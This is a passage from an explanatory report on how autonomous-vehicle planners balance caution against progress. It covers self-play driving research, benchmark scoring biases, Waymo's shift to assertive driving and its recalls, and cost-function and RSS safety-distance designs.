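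GigaFlow varied the reward weights from car to car, so the policy was exposed to many driving styles during training. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this an effective but resource-intensive remedy for overfitting to one kind of traffic. They did not test GigaFlow itself, whose software is not public. The 17.5-year figure comes from GigaFlow's long-distance test, which Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* as a self-play evaluation. BehaviorBench's policy was also nearly faultless in self-play. GigaFlow's results among recorded drivers are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar drivers, although the recorded drivers could not react to it. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GigaFlow trained entirely on synthetic maps.

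Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system similar to GigaFlow for the streets of Tartu, in Estonia. On three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator, their best results were 30, 27 and 23 out of 100, compared with GigaFlow's 93, 99 and 92. GigaFlow had about 10,000 years of driving experience (42 years an hour for ten days), while their two policies had 57 and 630 years. They also used smaller networks and did not train on CARLA's maps, so we can't attribute the gap to experience alone.

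Some of the failures look like freezing. When the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars braked and neither acted to end the standoff. The policies became blocked in 17 per cent of the scenarios, either in a standoff like this or because they did not finish a tight turn. An assertive policy can therefore still get stuck if the other driver doesn't respond as its copies did.

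The policy learned to yield at stop signs without always stopping at the line. Its training reward had no penalty for driving past a stop line, because most such lines on the Tartu map are yield lines. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of them, there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. CARLA counts all three as the same offence, although in most cases the car gave way if anyone needed it to.

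### Does a cautious style crash more?

In IDM traffic, BehaviorBench's cautious style collides slightly more often than its normal style, which Distelzweig and colleagues suggest is due to hesitation. The realism test gives this explanation some support. When every car in a scene drove in the same style, the cautious style had a worse collision rating than both the normal and aggressive styles.

The reward weights complicate this explanation, because the cautious and normal styles have the same collision penalty. The cautious style gets its goal reward only if it arrives at less than 5 m/s, compared with 20 m/s for the normal style, and its reward favours smooth driving more strongly. It also aims for a line half a metre off the middle of the lane, which leaves less room on one side. Some of its extra collisions could come from that offset rather than from hesitation.

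The simulated drivers also limit the test. An IDM driver can't become impatient or misread a pause as an invitation to go, the main ways hesitation might cause a crash among human drivers. The test could therefore miss the effect of hesitation on real roads or, because of the offset, exaggerate it.

### Combining a cautious planner with a bold one

Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid in which PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its fifteen candidates scores above zero. If all of them would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid takes the eight actions to which the self-play policy assigns the highest probability, simulates one second of each and carries out the best.

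In IDM traffic, the hybrid reached 66.7 per cent of the goals in the interactive scenes and caused collisions in only 0.5 per cent of those scenes, fewer than either of its component planners. It had the highest score in both sets, with 48.5 in the interactive scenes and 65.8 in the random scenes. In replayed recordings, it caused collisions in 14.6 per cent of the interactive scenes.

In the interactive scenes, the hybrid's score gradually fell when it simulated the self-play actions for longer than one second, but a longer planning horizon made little difference in the random scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed forecast, which makes the planner more conservative the further ahead it looks.

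*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model that generates varied trajectories like those in recorded traffic. Fan, Cui and colleagues compared this planner with Diffusion-ES, an earlier one that improves such trajectories by evolutionary search. The table shows scores on interPlan, the set of difficult scenes.

| Type of scene | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-ES | SAH-Drive |
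|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 48 | 13 | 47 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 9 | 52 | 78 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Accident zone | 0 | 51 | 44 |
| All eight types | 42 | 57 | 64 |

PDM-Closed does well when it should brake and badly when it has to go around something. Diffusion-ES does the reverse, and Fan and colleagues report that it hit pedestrians who appeared suddenly. Plain IDM shows PDM-Closed's pattern most clearly, scoring 66 for jaywalking and 0 for overtaking. It can only follow its lane and brake, so it can do well with pedestrians without judging when to be careful.

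SAH-Drive switches between its two planners according to their recent scores. It used the diffusion planner 7 per cent of the time in one ordinary intersection scene and 43 per cent in one overtaking scene. But the switching adds less than it appears to from the table, because the diffusion planner alone scored 62 overall, with 44 for jaywalking and 74 for overtaking. Most of the improvement over PDM-Closed must come from the extra manoeuvres, as in the 2025 study that added lane changes to a rule-based planner. The scores for single types of scene are also uncertain, since the rule-based planner scored only 29 for jaywalking on its own, although it is based on PDM-Closed, which scored 48.

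### Sixteen planners that collided less

If choosing the lowest cost made planners timid, all planners that do so should behave alike. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen of them in November 2026. Each combined one of four methods for finding a path with one of four methods for choosing the car's motion along it. They replaced the learned planner in UniAD, a model that turns camera images into a driving plan, and used the same detected objects and forecasts. The tests covered 436 scenes in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

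All sixteen methods collided less often per step driven than UniAD's own planner. The two best also completed more of the route, while the other fourteen drove more slowly and completed less of it. Their scores ranged from 26 to 42, and UniAD's planner scored 32. The weakest method fixed the path and chose only the speed. Look had tuned its weights on a different benchmark, and with them it barely accelerated from the starting speed of 1 m/s.

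The best planner could steer around a standing car. It hit the car in 13 of 80 scenes, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31. The best planner also started more slowly, so Look checked whether caution alone explained its advantage. It gained 4.0 points in scenes where it was much slower than UniAD's planner over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in scenes where the two speeds were almost equal. Its advantage therefore came mainly from better manoeuvres.

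Driving slowly even did harm in some scenes. When another car steered at the ego vehicle, the best planner had no advantage on average. In the scenes where it lost by the most, it was hit because it was slower, while UniAD's faster planner had already gone past by the time the other car arrived.

### How the scores reward waiting

BehaviorBench's two main planners look quite different on the older nuPlan benchmarks. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps and compared it with PDM-Closed in IDM traffic, on the mostly ordinary Val14 scenes and on interPlan.

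| | Val14: PDM-Closed | Val14: self-play | interPlan: PDM-Closed | interPlan: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 92.1 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Progress along the route | 90.3 | 92.3 | 44.9 | 69.6 |
| Avoiding collisions | 97.9 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Time to collision | 93.8 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 65.0 |
| Comfort | 94.7 | 39.2 | 93.8 | 11.3 |
| Driving in the right direction | 100 | 92.1 | 100 | 61.3 |

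On interPlan, the self-play policy completed 70 per cent of the route and PDM-Closed 45 per cent, with almost equal collision scores. Their overall scores are practically the same because the self-play policy lost on other terms what it gained on progress. Some of those losses were justified. Its direction score suggests that it often drove on the wrong side of the road, so not all of its extra progress was legitimate assertiveness.

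The time-to-collision term usually projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed, so it can penalise a merge that is safe because the driver behind slows down. This gives the score the same fixed forecast that predict-then-plan uses. PDM-Closed has an advantage because, as Look notes, it chooses its trajectories with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own metric.

Counting only at-fault collisions favours waiting in two ways. BehaviorBench's rules exempt a stationary ego vehicle, and they count a collision from the side or from behind only if the ego vehicle was changing lanes. A planner that stops at the end of a ramp therefore incurs no collision penalty while it waits, but one that merges can be penalised even when another vehicle hits it from the side or from behind.

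Polite traffic makes waiting look harmless too, because IDM drivers stop behind a hesitating car. But it can also favour pushing in, because the same drivers brake for any car that gets in front. *Bench4Merge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a merging planner trained by reinforcement learning. The planner succeeded in 85 per cent of merges among IDM cars, but in only 35 to 55 per cent among cars that had learned from recordings of dense traffic. The lowest rate was at medium density, which is hard to explain and suggests that the individual figures are rough.

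Even human driving loses points in IDM traffic. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports scores for replaying the human driver's recorded trajectory in each Val14 scene. The replay scores 93.5 when the other cars also follow the recording, but 80.3 when they follow the IDM, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. The drop means that a high score partly measures how well a planner fits the simulated drivers. PDM-Closed's higher score doesn't show that it drives better than the human, because a replay can't adjust to changed traffic.

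Averaging merge times only over completed merges can make a planner that often fails look fast. In the 2019 experiment by Saxena and colleagues, one test used stop-and-go traffic in which drivers differed in how readily they made room. A conventional planner that ignored other drivers' reactions averaged 8.4 seconds per completed merge, while the learned policy averaged 18.0. But the conventional planner completed only 22 per cent of its merges, compared with 87 per cent for the learned policy.

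The same experiment indicates when a benchmark can distinguish the two kinds of planner. Saxena and colleagues tried 60 combinations of traffic and gap length, and a conventional planner did better in only one, by 95 per cent to 93.5. The gaps there were 8 metres long, twice the length of a car, so the planner could merge without anyone making room. BehaviorBench's interactive scenes put more weight on negotiation, and an unfinished trip scores zero, which may favour assertive planners. Scenes in its realism test last 9.1 seconds, and if the driving tests are equally short, a planner that sensibly waits five seconds for a gap may run out of time.

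## What happened when companies made their cars more assertive?

Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive in 2025, and riders, pedestrians and police noticed. The company's published crash figures show no sign that the change did harm, but they combine all software versions, so the effect of the change can't be isolated. Waymo's recalls and freeway restrictions in 2026 had other stated causes, mainly cars that failed to recognise closed lanes or prioritised the wrong hazard. Tesla lets drivers choose a driving style, but had to withdraw part of what it offered because it broke the law.

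### From deferential to assertive

For years, when a Waymo in San Francisco reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it always let the other car go first, according to Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* The usual rule gives priority to the car on the right, so a car that always yields gives up its turn even when it has priority.

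The first reports of a change came in June 2025, when SFist, a local news site, summarised a San Francisco Chronicle article about Waymos rolling forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". By the end of the year, Bindley reported that a Waymo that arrived first at a stop was more likely to take its turn.

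Waymo confirmed the change in Bindley's Wall Street Journal article of December 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said it aimed to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The rider who once sat behind a double-parked car for several minutes had avoided taking Waymos downtown. She now takes them there and finds that they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely.

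David Margines, another product director at Waymo, gave a second reason in the Chronicle, arguing that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect other drivers to do. SFist adds that the more humanlike behaviour also made the cars safer, according to Waymo's own data, which the site had not seen.

The first reason fits how queues work, since one long wait delays everyone behind. The second depends on what people have learned to expect. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian, told the Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Many human drivers do the same, but it surprised Schreiber because he was used to the older, more deferential Waymos. A more assertive style can therefore make a car less predictable for a while, even if it eventually makes the car more predictable.

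Neither director explained what Waymo had changed in the software. Ludwick gave one concrete example, which concerns the manoeuvres available to the car. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it. The new behaviour at four-way stops could come from different weights, a better forecast of other drivers, or a longer planning horizon.

### Taking a turn and breaking a rule

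Press reports described very different behaviour as assertive. Sometimes the cars were negotiating with other road users for space they both wanted, and sometimes they broke traffic rules when nobody else seems to have wanted the space.

| What the car did | Contested space? | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Went first at a four-way stop after arriving first | yes | no |
| Set off with the car beside it at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn | yes | probably |
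| Rolled forward before a pedestrian had left the crosswalk | yes | technically, according to SFist |
| Crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | only with oncoming traffic | yes, to avoid blocking the road |
| Changed lanes without signalling | not reported | probably |
| Made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign | apparently not | yes |

The U-turn happened in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, in September 2025. Two police officers looking for impaired drivers saw a Waymo turn in front of them and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers couldn't issue a ticket, because California law at the time provided no way to cite a car without a driver.

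The break-even rule doesn't apply to that U-turn, since nobody had to give way. The generic utility weights collision risk and traffic violations separately, so a designer can make a car more assertive at merges without making it more likely to disobey a sign. The car in San Bruno may have given the traffic rule too little weight, or it may have failed to read the sign. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents.

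The missing signal also counts against Margines's argument. A car that changes lanes without indicating is harder to predict, however confidently it moves.

Waymo said it had intentionally made its cars more assertive but had not set out to make them break the law, according to Bindley's paraphrase on KRWG. Ludwick told the Journal that the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules sometimes conflict. With the delivery truck, for example, one rule forbids crossing the line and another forbids obstructing traffic. This is a reasonable defence of crossing the line but not of the U-turn, where no competing rule is apparent.

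These accounts also vary in quality. The police saw the U-turn themselves, but the report of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign came from a resident who had heard it from a friend. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. Nobody counted how often such incidents happened before or after the change.

### When a new forecast cancelled a correct wait

In one case from the same months, Waymo has explained in detail why its cars went when they should have waited. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. Some of them had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights turned off or the bus pulled in its stop arm.

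Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify it as impeding the bus and needing to move. The features already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions.

A hypothetical example shows how a forecast can do this while every weight stays the same. Suppose driving past the stopped bus has a penalty of 10, and blocking a bus that is trying to leave has a penalty of 20. If *p* is the probability that the bus is trying to leave, then the car moves when

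$$20\,p > 10 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.5$$

The car stays where it is with the old forecast of 0.3 and drives past the bus with the new forecast of 0.6. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from putting the need to get out of the way above the duty to stay put. In the example, that amounts to not letting the car move while the lights are flashing, whatever the value of *p*.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

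This recall report comes closer than any of Waymo's others to addressing the choice between yielding and going. But Waymo doesn't mention the assertive style in it, and the faulty release came about three months after the first reports of bolder driving, so the two changes may be unrelated.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The most serious regulatory action against Waymo so far concerns cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

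| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
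| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo confirms a freeway pause in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first is a perception error. The second looks more like misplaced caution than assertiveness, since the car swerves between cones to avoid another danger. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down whenever it might be in one.

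The incident that looks most like aggressive driving came just after the Burlingame one. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes how a Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan attributes this to software that can't interpret unusual situations, where a human driver would slow down and stay behind. If the software classified the patrol cars as slow traffic, ordinary weights could have led it to overtake. Without an explanation from Waymo, though, we can't rule out that a stronger preference for progress contributed.

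The California Department of Motor Vehicles based its restriction on the "imminent hazard" that repeated incursions posed to construction workers. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The published conditions don't mention merging or turn-taking. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week, and plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the nationwide pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

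Each of the two November recalls appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that at the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane fault was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

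Two other federal actions concern surface streets. In May, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports no findings from either agency.

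### Did the crash rate change?

On its safety page, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The closed-lane incidents do not affect these figures, because the comparison excludes freeways and Waymo reported no collisions in those incidents.

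Waymo mostly pools its miles across software releases because, it says, splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. The independent study by Teoh and colleagues can't be used to measure the effect of the new style either, since its data stop at the end of 2024, before anyone reported the change.

Older publications allow a rough split of the crash data into before and after the first press reports of assertive driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It appeared online in May 2025, just before those reports. The table sets the results in Waymo's summary of that paper beside the latest ones.

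| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | First 56.7 million miles | All 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer | 96% fewer |
| With pedestrians | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| With cyclists | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| With motorcyclists | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Intersections matter most here because a car that takes its turn too boldly would be likely to crash there. Over the full distance, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes, while human drivers would have had about 404. If the human rate per mile was constant, about 84 of those 404 would have happened in the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer over that distance, or about 3. That leaves about 12 in the next 214.6 million miles, which is again 96 per cent fewer than the roughly 320 human drivers would have had.

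So the more assertive cars did not obviously crash more at intersections. But a comparison of 3 crashes with 12 is very imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a 70 per cent fall in the rate per mile to an almost sixfold rise. Waymo also expanded into new areas and made many other changes to its software over that time, so even a clear difference might have had another cause.

Raw crash counts are even more misleading. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

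If the new style has reduced any type of crash, it should be rear-end crashes, since hesitation may cause some of them. Among the crash types with a clear difference between Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's advantage is also smallest for rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers over the same distance. These figures include crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of hesitation.

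None of these figures counts a Waymo that makes the driver behind brake hard, or makes a pedestrian jump back, unless there is contact.

### When the driver picks the style

A person in the driver's seat supervises Tesla's Full Self-Driving software and chooses how boldly the car drives. In late 2021, Tesla offered three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. In Assertive, the car followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often to gain speed. The bolder settings could also include rolling stops.

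A rolling stop meant going through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting. The car did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and only where every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. With the gentle acceleration and braking used in the IDM example, this saves about two seconds. The function let the car break a rule to save time, but it had nothing to do with yielding, since it worked only when there was nobody to negotiate with.

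After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in early 2022 and used a software update to disable rolling stops, which are illegal. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by them. It kept the profiles, so drivers could still choose shorter gaps and more lane changes.

Tesla has since added faster profiles. When it released one called Mad Max in October 2025, NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. That responsibility is harder to assign in a robotaxi, whose passengers don't drive or set its driving style. In both cases, a driver behind the car who has to brake has no say in that style.

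Crash rates for each selectable driving profile would be hard to interpret. People who choose the most assertive setting probably differ from those who choose the mildest, and the same person may choose the assertive setting for an empty freeway and the mild one for a school run.

### What a fair test would need

Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have published a controlled comparison of driving styles. Waymo could run one by randomly assigning the old and new styles to cars in the same city at the same time, so that the two groups differed only in style.

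Injury crashes would be a slow way to judge the result, because Waymo has only about 0.67 of them per million miles. If one driving style doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 73 million miles in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months in spring 2026, so the trial would take between four and five months at that pace. Detecting a 20 per cent increase would take about 1.3 billion miles, or more than six years.

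Hard braking by the driver behind is much more common than injury, and the cars' own sensors could measure it. A trial that recorded this braking and the time each car waited at junctions could compare conservative and assertive driving much sooner than one that counted injuries. It would also show whether assertive cars saved passengers time by taking safe gaps or by making other drivers brake.

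## How should the trade-off between caution and progress be set?

A designer can change the utility, impose a hard safety limit and seek progress within it, or copy good human drivers. Each option depends on a value judgement, such as how much another driver's delay should count. A reasonable combination is to limit the danger and braking that a car may impose on others, and use the utility to choose among the manoeuvres that remain. But in dense traffic, a small change to such a limit can permit almost every merge or forbid them all.

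### Counting other people's costs

The generic utility includes only the ego vehicle's own progress and comfort. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, add the other driver's reward, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets the weight of each reward:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_\text{self} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_\text{other}$$

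A driver at 0° is egoistic and ignores the other's reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weights both rewards equally, and a driver at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other's. A driver at −45° is competitive and treats the other's loss as a gain.

On the ramp, suppose that waiting has a cost of 50 seconds for the ego vehicle, giving way has a cost of 5 seconds for the driver behind the gap, and a conflict has a cost of 1,000 for each of them. If the driver gives way with probability *q*, a prosocial ego vehicle goes when

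$$(1-q)(1000 + 1000) + 5q < 50 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.977$$

| Whose costs the planner counts | Goes only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle's (0°) | 0.95 |
| The ego vehicle's and the main-lane driver's, equally (45°) | 0.977 |
| Both of these and the 250 seconds lost by the queue on the ramp | 0.85 |
| The ego vehicle's minus the main-lane driver's (−45°) | always goes |

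Raising the angle from 0° to 45° makes the car more likely to yield, mainly because a conflict now counts twice. The driver's 5-second delay hardly matters. Adding the queue has a larger effect in the opposite direction, so counting other people's costs can make a car more or less assertive, depending on which people the designer includes.

The effect also depends on the horizon. If a planner counted only one second of waiting, it would yield at any angle above about 11°, even to a driver who was certain to give way.

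At −45°, the other driver's loss in a crash cancels out the ego vehicle's own, so the planner goes no matter how likely a crash is. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an automated car could become more competitive while merging, but their planner keeps its safety constraints separate from the angle. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it doesn't fit neatly under either "self" or "other". The paper instead uses an angle to weigh individual rewards, such as progress, against a group reward for keeping the cars apart. A larger angle again pushes towards caution.

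The best evidence for social value orientation comes from predicting how drivers move. Schwarting and colleagues tested it on 92 recorded merges on a US highway. Estimating each driver's orientation during the merge reduced the error in predicted positions by 25 per cent, compared with a forecast that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. A game-theoretic forecast that assumed everyone was egoistic reduced it by only 5 per cent. The researchers tested their planner's driving only in simulation, where it found a driver who would yield and turned left in front of that car.

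Crosato, Wei and colleagues attribute the freezing robot problem to planners overestimating collision risk. To counter it, they add social value orientation to a reinforcement-learning reward. A new weight in the reward can offset the overestimate, but it doesn't correct the forecast.

### Penalising inconvenience

A courtesy term penalises only the inconvenience that the ego vehicle adds. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed it because planners that exploit other drivers' reactions had begun to cut people off. Their cost function is

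$$C = C_\text{self} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; C_H - C_H^\text{alt}\bigr)$$

Here *C*<sub>H</sub> is the human driver's cost under the ego vehicle's plan, *C*<sub>H</sub><sup>alt</sup> is that driver's cost in a comparison case, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The ego vehicle is not rewarded for making the driver better off than in the comparison case.

In the earlier lane-change example, merging behind the other car took 4 seconds longer than merging ahead. If merging ahead delays the other driver by 5 seconds, a planner with this courtesy term merges ahead only when λ is below 0.8. The term therefore usually makes the planner leave larger gaps or yield. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a car with a higher λ left more room when merging ahead of another car, and when traffic was slightly faster it merged behind. It also waited for an oncoming driver before turning left.

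The comparison case can reverse this. Sun and colleagues simulated a human turning right onto a road where the automated car was approaching from the left. They tried three comparison cases:

- the automated car is absent
- the automated car does whatever helps the human most
- the automated car carries on as before

In the first two cases, the human could have turned at once, so the courteous car slows down to avoid inconveniencing them. In the third, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous car can go first without adding any inconvenience, and it does.

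Choosing the comparison case means deciding what the other driver is entitled to. Main-lane traffic has priority over a car merging from a ramp, so the natural comparison is the main-lane driver's undisturbed drive. At a four-way stop, a driver who arrives second should wait, so a planner that arrives first and compares against an undisturbed drive will give up its own turn.

Consideration can also save time for both sides. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, put an automated car and a human driver side by side in a simulator, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. The automated car maximised

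$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

where *R*<sub>R</sub> is its own reward, *R*<sub>H</sub> is the human's, and α is a "selfishness factor". Nineteen licensed drivers took part. They merged significantly faster when α was 0.6 than when it was 1, and a balanced factor shortened the automated car's merges too. But each car was occupying space that the other one wanted. On a ramp, the main-lane driver gains nothing from letting somebody in, so the benefit may not carry over.

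*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* found a trade-off between traffic flow and safety across whole road networks. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy it calls Egoism moved traffic better than Altruism at the same level of courtesy, but was less safe. Courteous cars could still benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic.

### Rewarding active interaction

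*Towards Active Motion Planning in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2023) pushes the other way, towards assertiveness. It adds a term for "interaction activeness", *A*, to a planner's existing utility *U*, with a weight *w*:

$$U_\text{new} = U + w\,A$$

The term comes from a model of driving in which the other driver also behaves rationally. On average, it raised the success rate of leaving a simulated highway within a set distance by 8.8 per cent, and the paper reports no loss of safety. If the increase is relative, a success rate of 60 per cent would rise to about 65 per cent, and if it is in percentage points, to about 69 per cent.

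The term improved both sampling-based and game-theoretic planners, which suggests that it isn't tied to one method of choosing a trajectory. The designer still has to choose *w*, and a weight that suits simulated drivers who behave rationally could make the planner too assertive around a distracted driver.

### A hard limit with progress inside it

Weights always allow enough progress to compensate for some danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, instead propose limits that no amount of progress can override. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, turns the legal duty of care into formulas based on five rules:

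1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose that the front car brakes as hard as anybody could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time. It then brakes at a rate that its driver can be relied on to reach. The smallest distance that prevents a collision is

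$$d_\text{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_\text{accel}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_\text{accel})^2}{2a_\text{rear}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_\text{front}}\right]_+$$

where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a*<sub>accel</sub> is the rear car's acceleration while it responds, and *a*<sub>rear</sub> and *a*<sub>front</sub> are the two braking rates. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

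In this example, one car follows another, both at 10 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 5.25 metres before it brakes and another 15.1 metres while stopping. The front car stops in 6.25 metres, so the safe distance is about 14.1 metres.

If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder after the response time, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. A planner can check each neighbouring car separately and apply the strictest result, which keeps the calculation fast.

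### Can the car still merge?

A merging car needs a safe distance at both ends. With 14.1 metres in front and behind, the 4-metre ego vehicle on the ramp needs a gap of about 32 metres, or 33 for a typical 4.5-metre car. The ordinary gaps in that lane are 18 metres long and the best one is 22, so the planner can't enter any of them, whatever weight it puts on delay. Other assumptions change the answer:

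| Assumptions | In front | Behind | Gap needed | Gaps it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.1 m | 14.1 m | 32 m | none |
| The driver behind takes 1 second to respond | 14.1 m | 22.8 m | 41 m | none |
| A front car could stop instantly | 20.4 m | 20.4 m | 45 m | none |
| A front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 7.9 m | 7.9 m | 20 m | the 22 m gap |
| A rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² | 6.6 m | 6.6 m | 17 m | all of them |

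Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that assumes the car in front may brake very hard is prepared for more situations but drives extremely defensively. They argue that regulators should set the values used in such assumptions, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

The response time in the second row is reasonable for a person, but with it the formula requires a gap of 22.8 metres, so every driver in the main lane, following at 18 metres, is too close to the car ahead. People in dense traffic assume that the car in front won't brake hard without a reason. An automated car that doesn't make this assumption will be conservative.

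RSS allows the ego vehicle to make other drivers adjust to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a duty of care that forbids any disturbance "over-cautious", since a car that followed it would block traffic. The ego vehicle can indicate, stay in its own lane, and enter once the driver behind has made enough room. With the first row's values, that driver would have to drop back by about 10 metres, which takes four and a half seconds at a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s². This helps only a planner that expects other drivers to respond to its signals.

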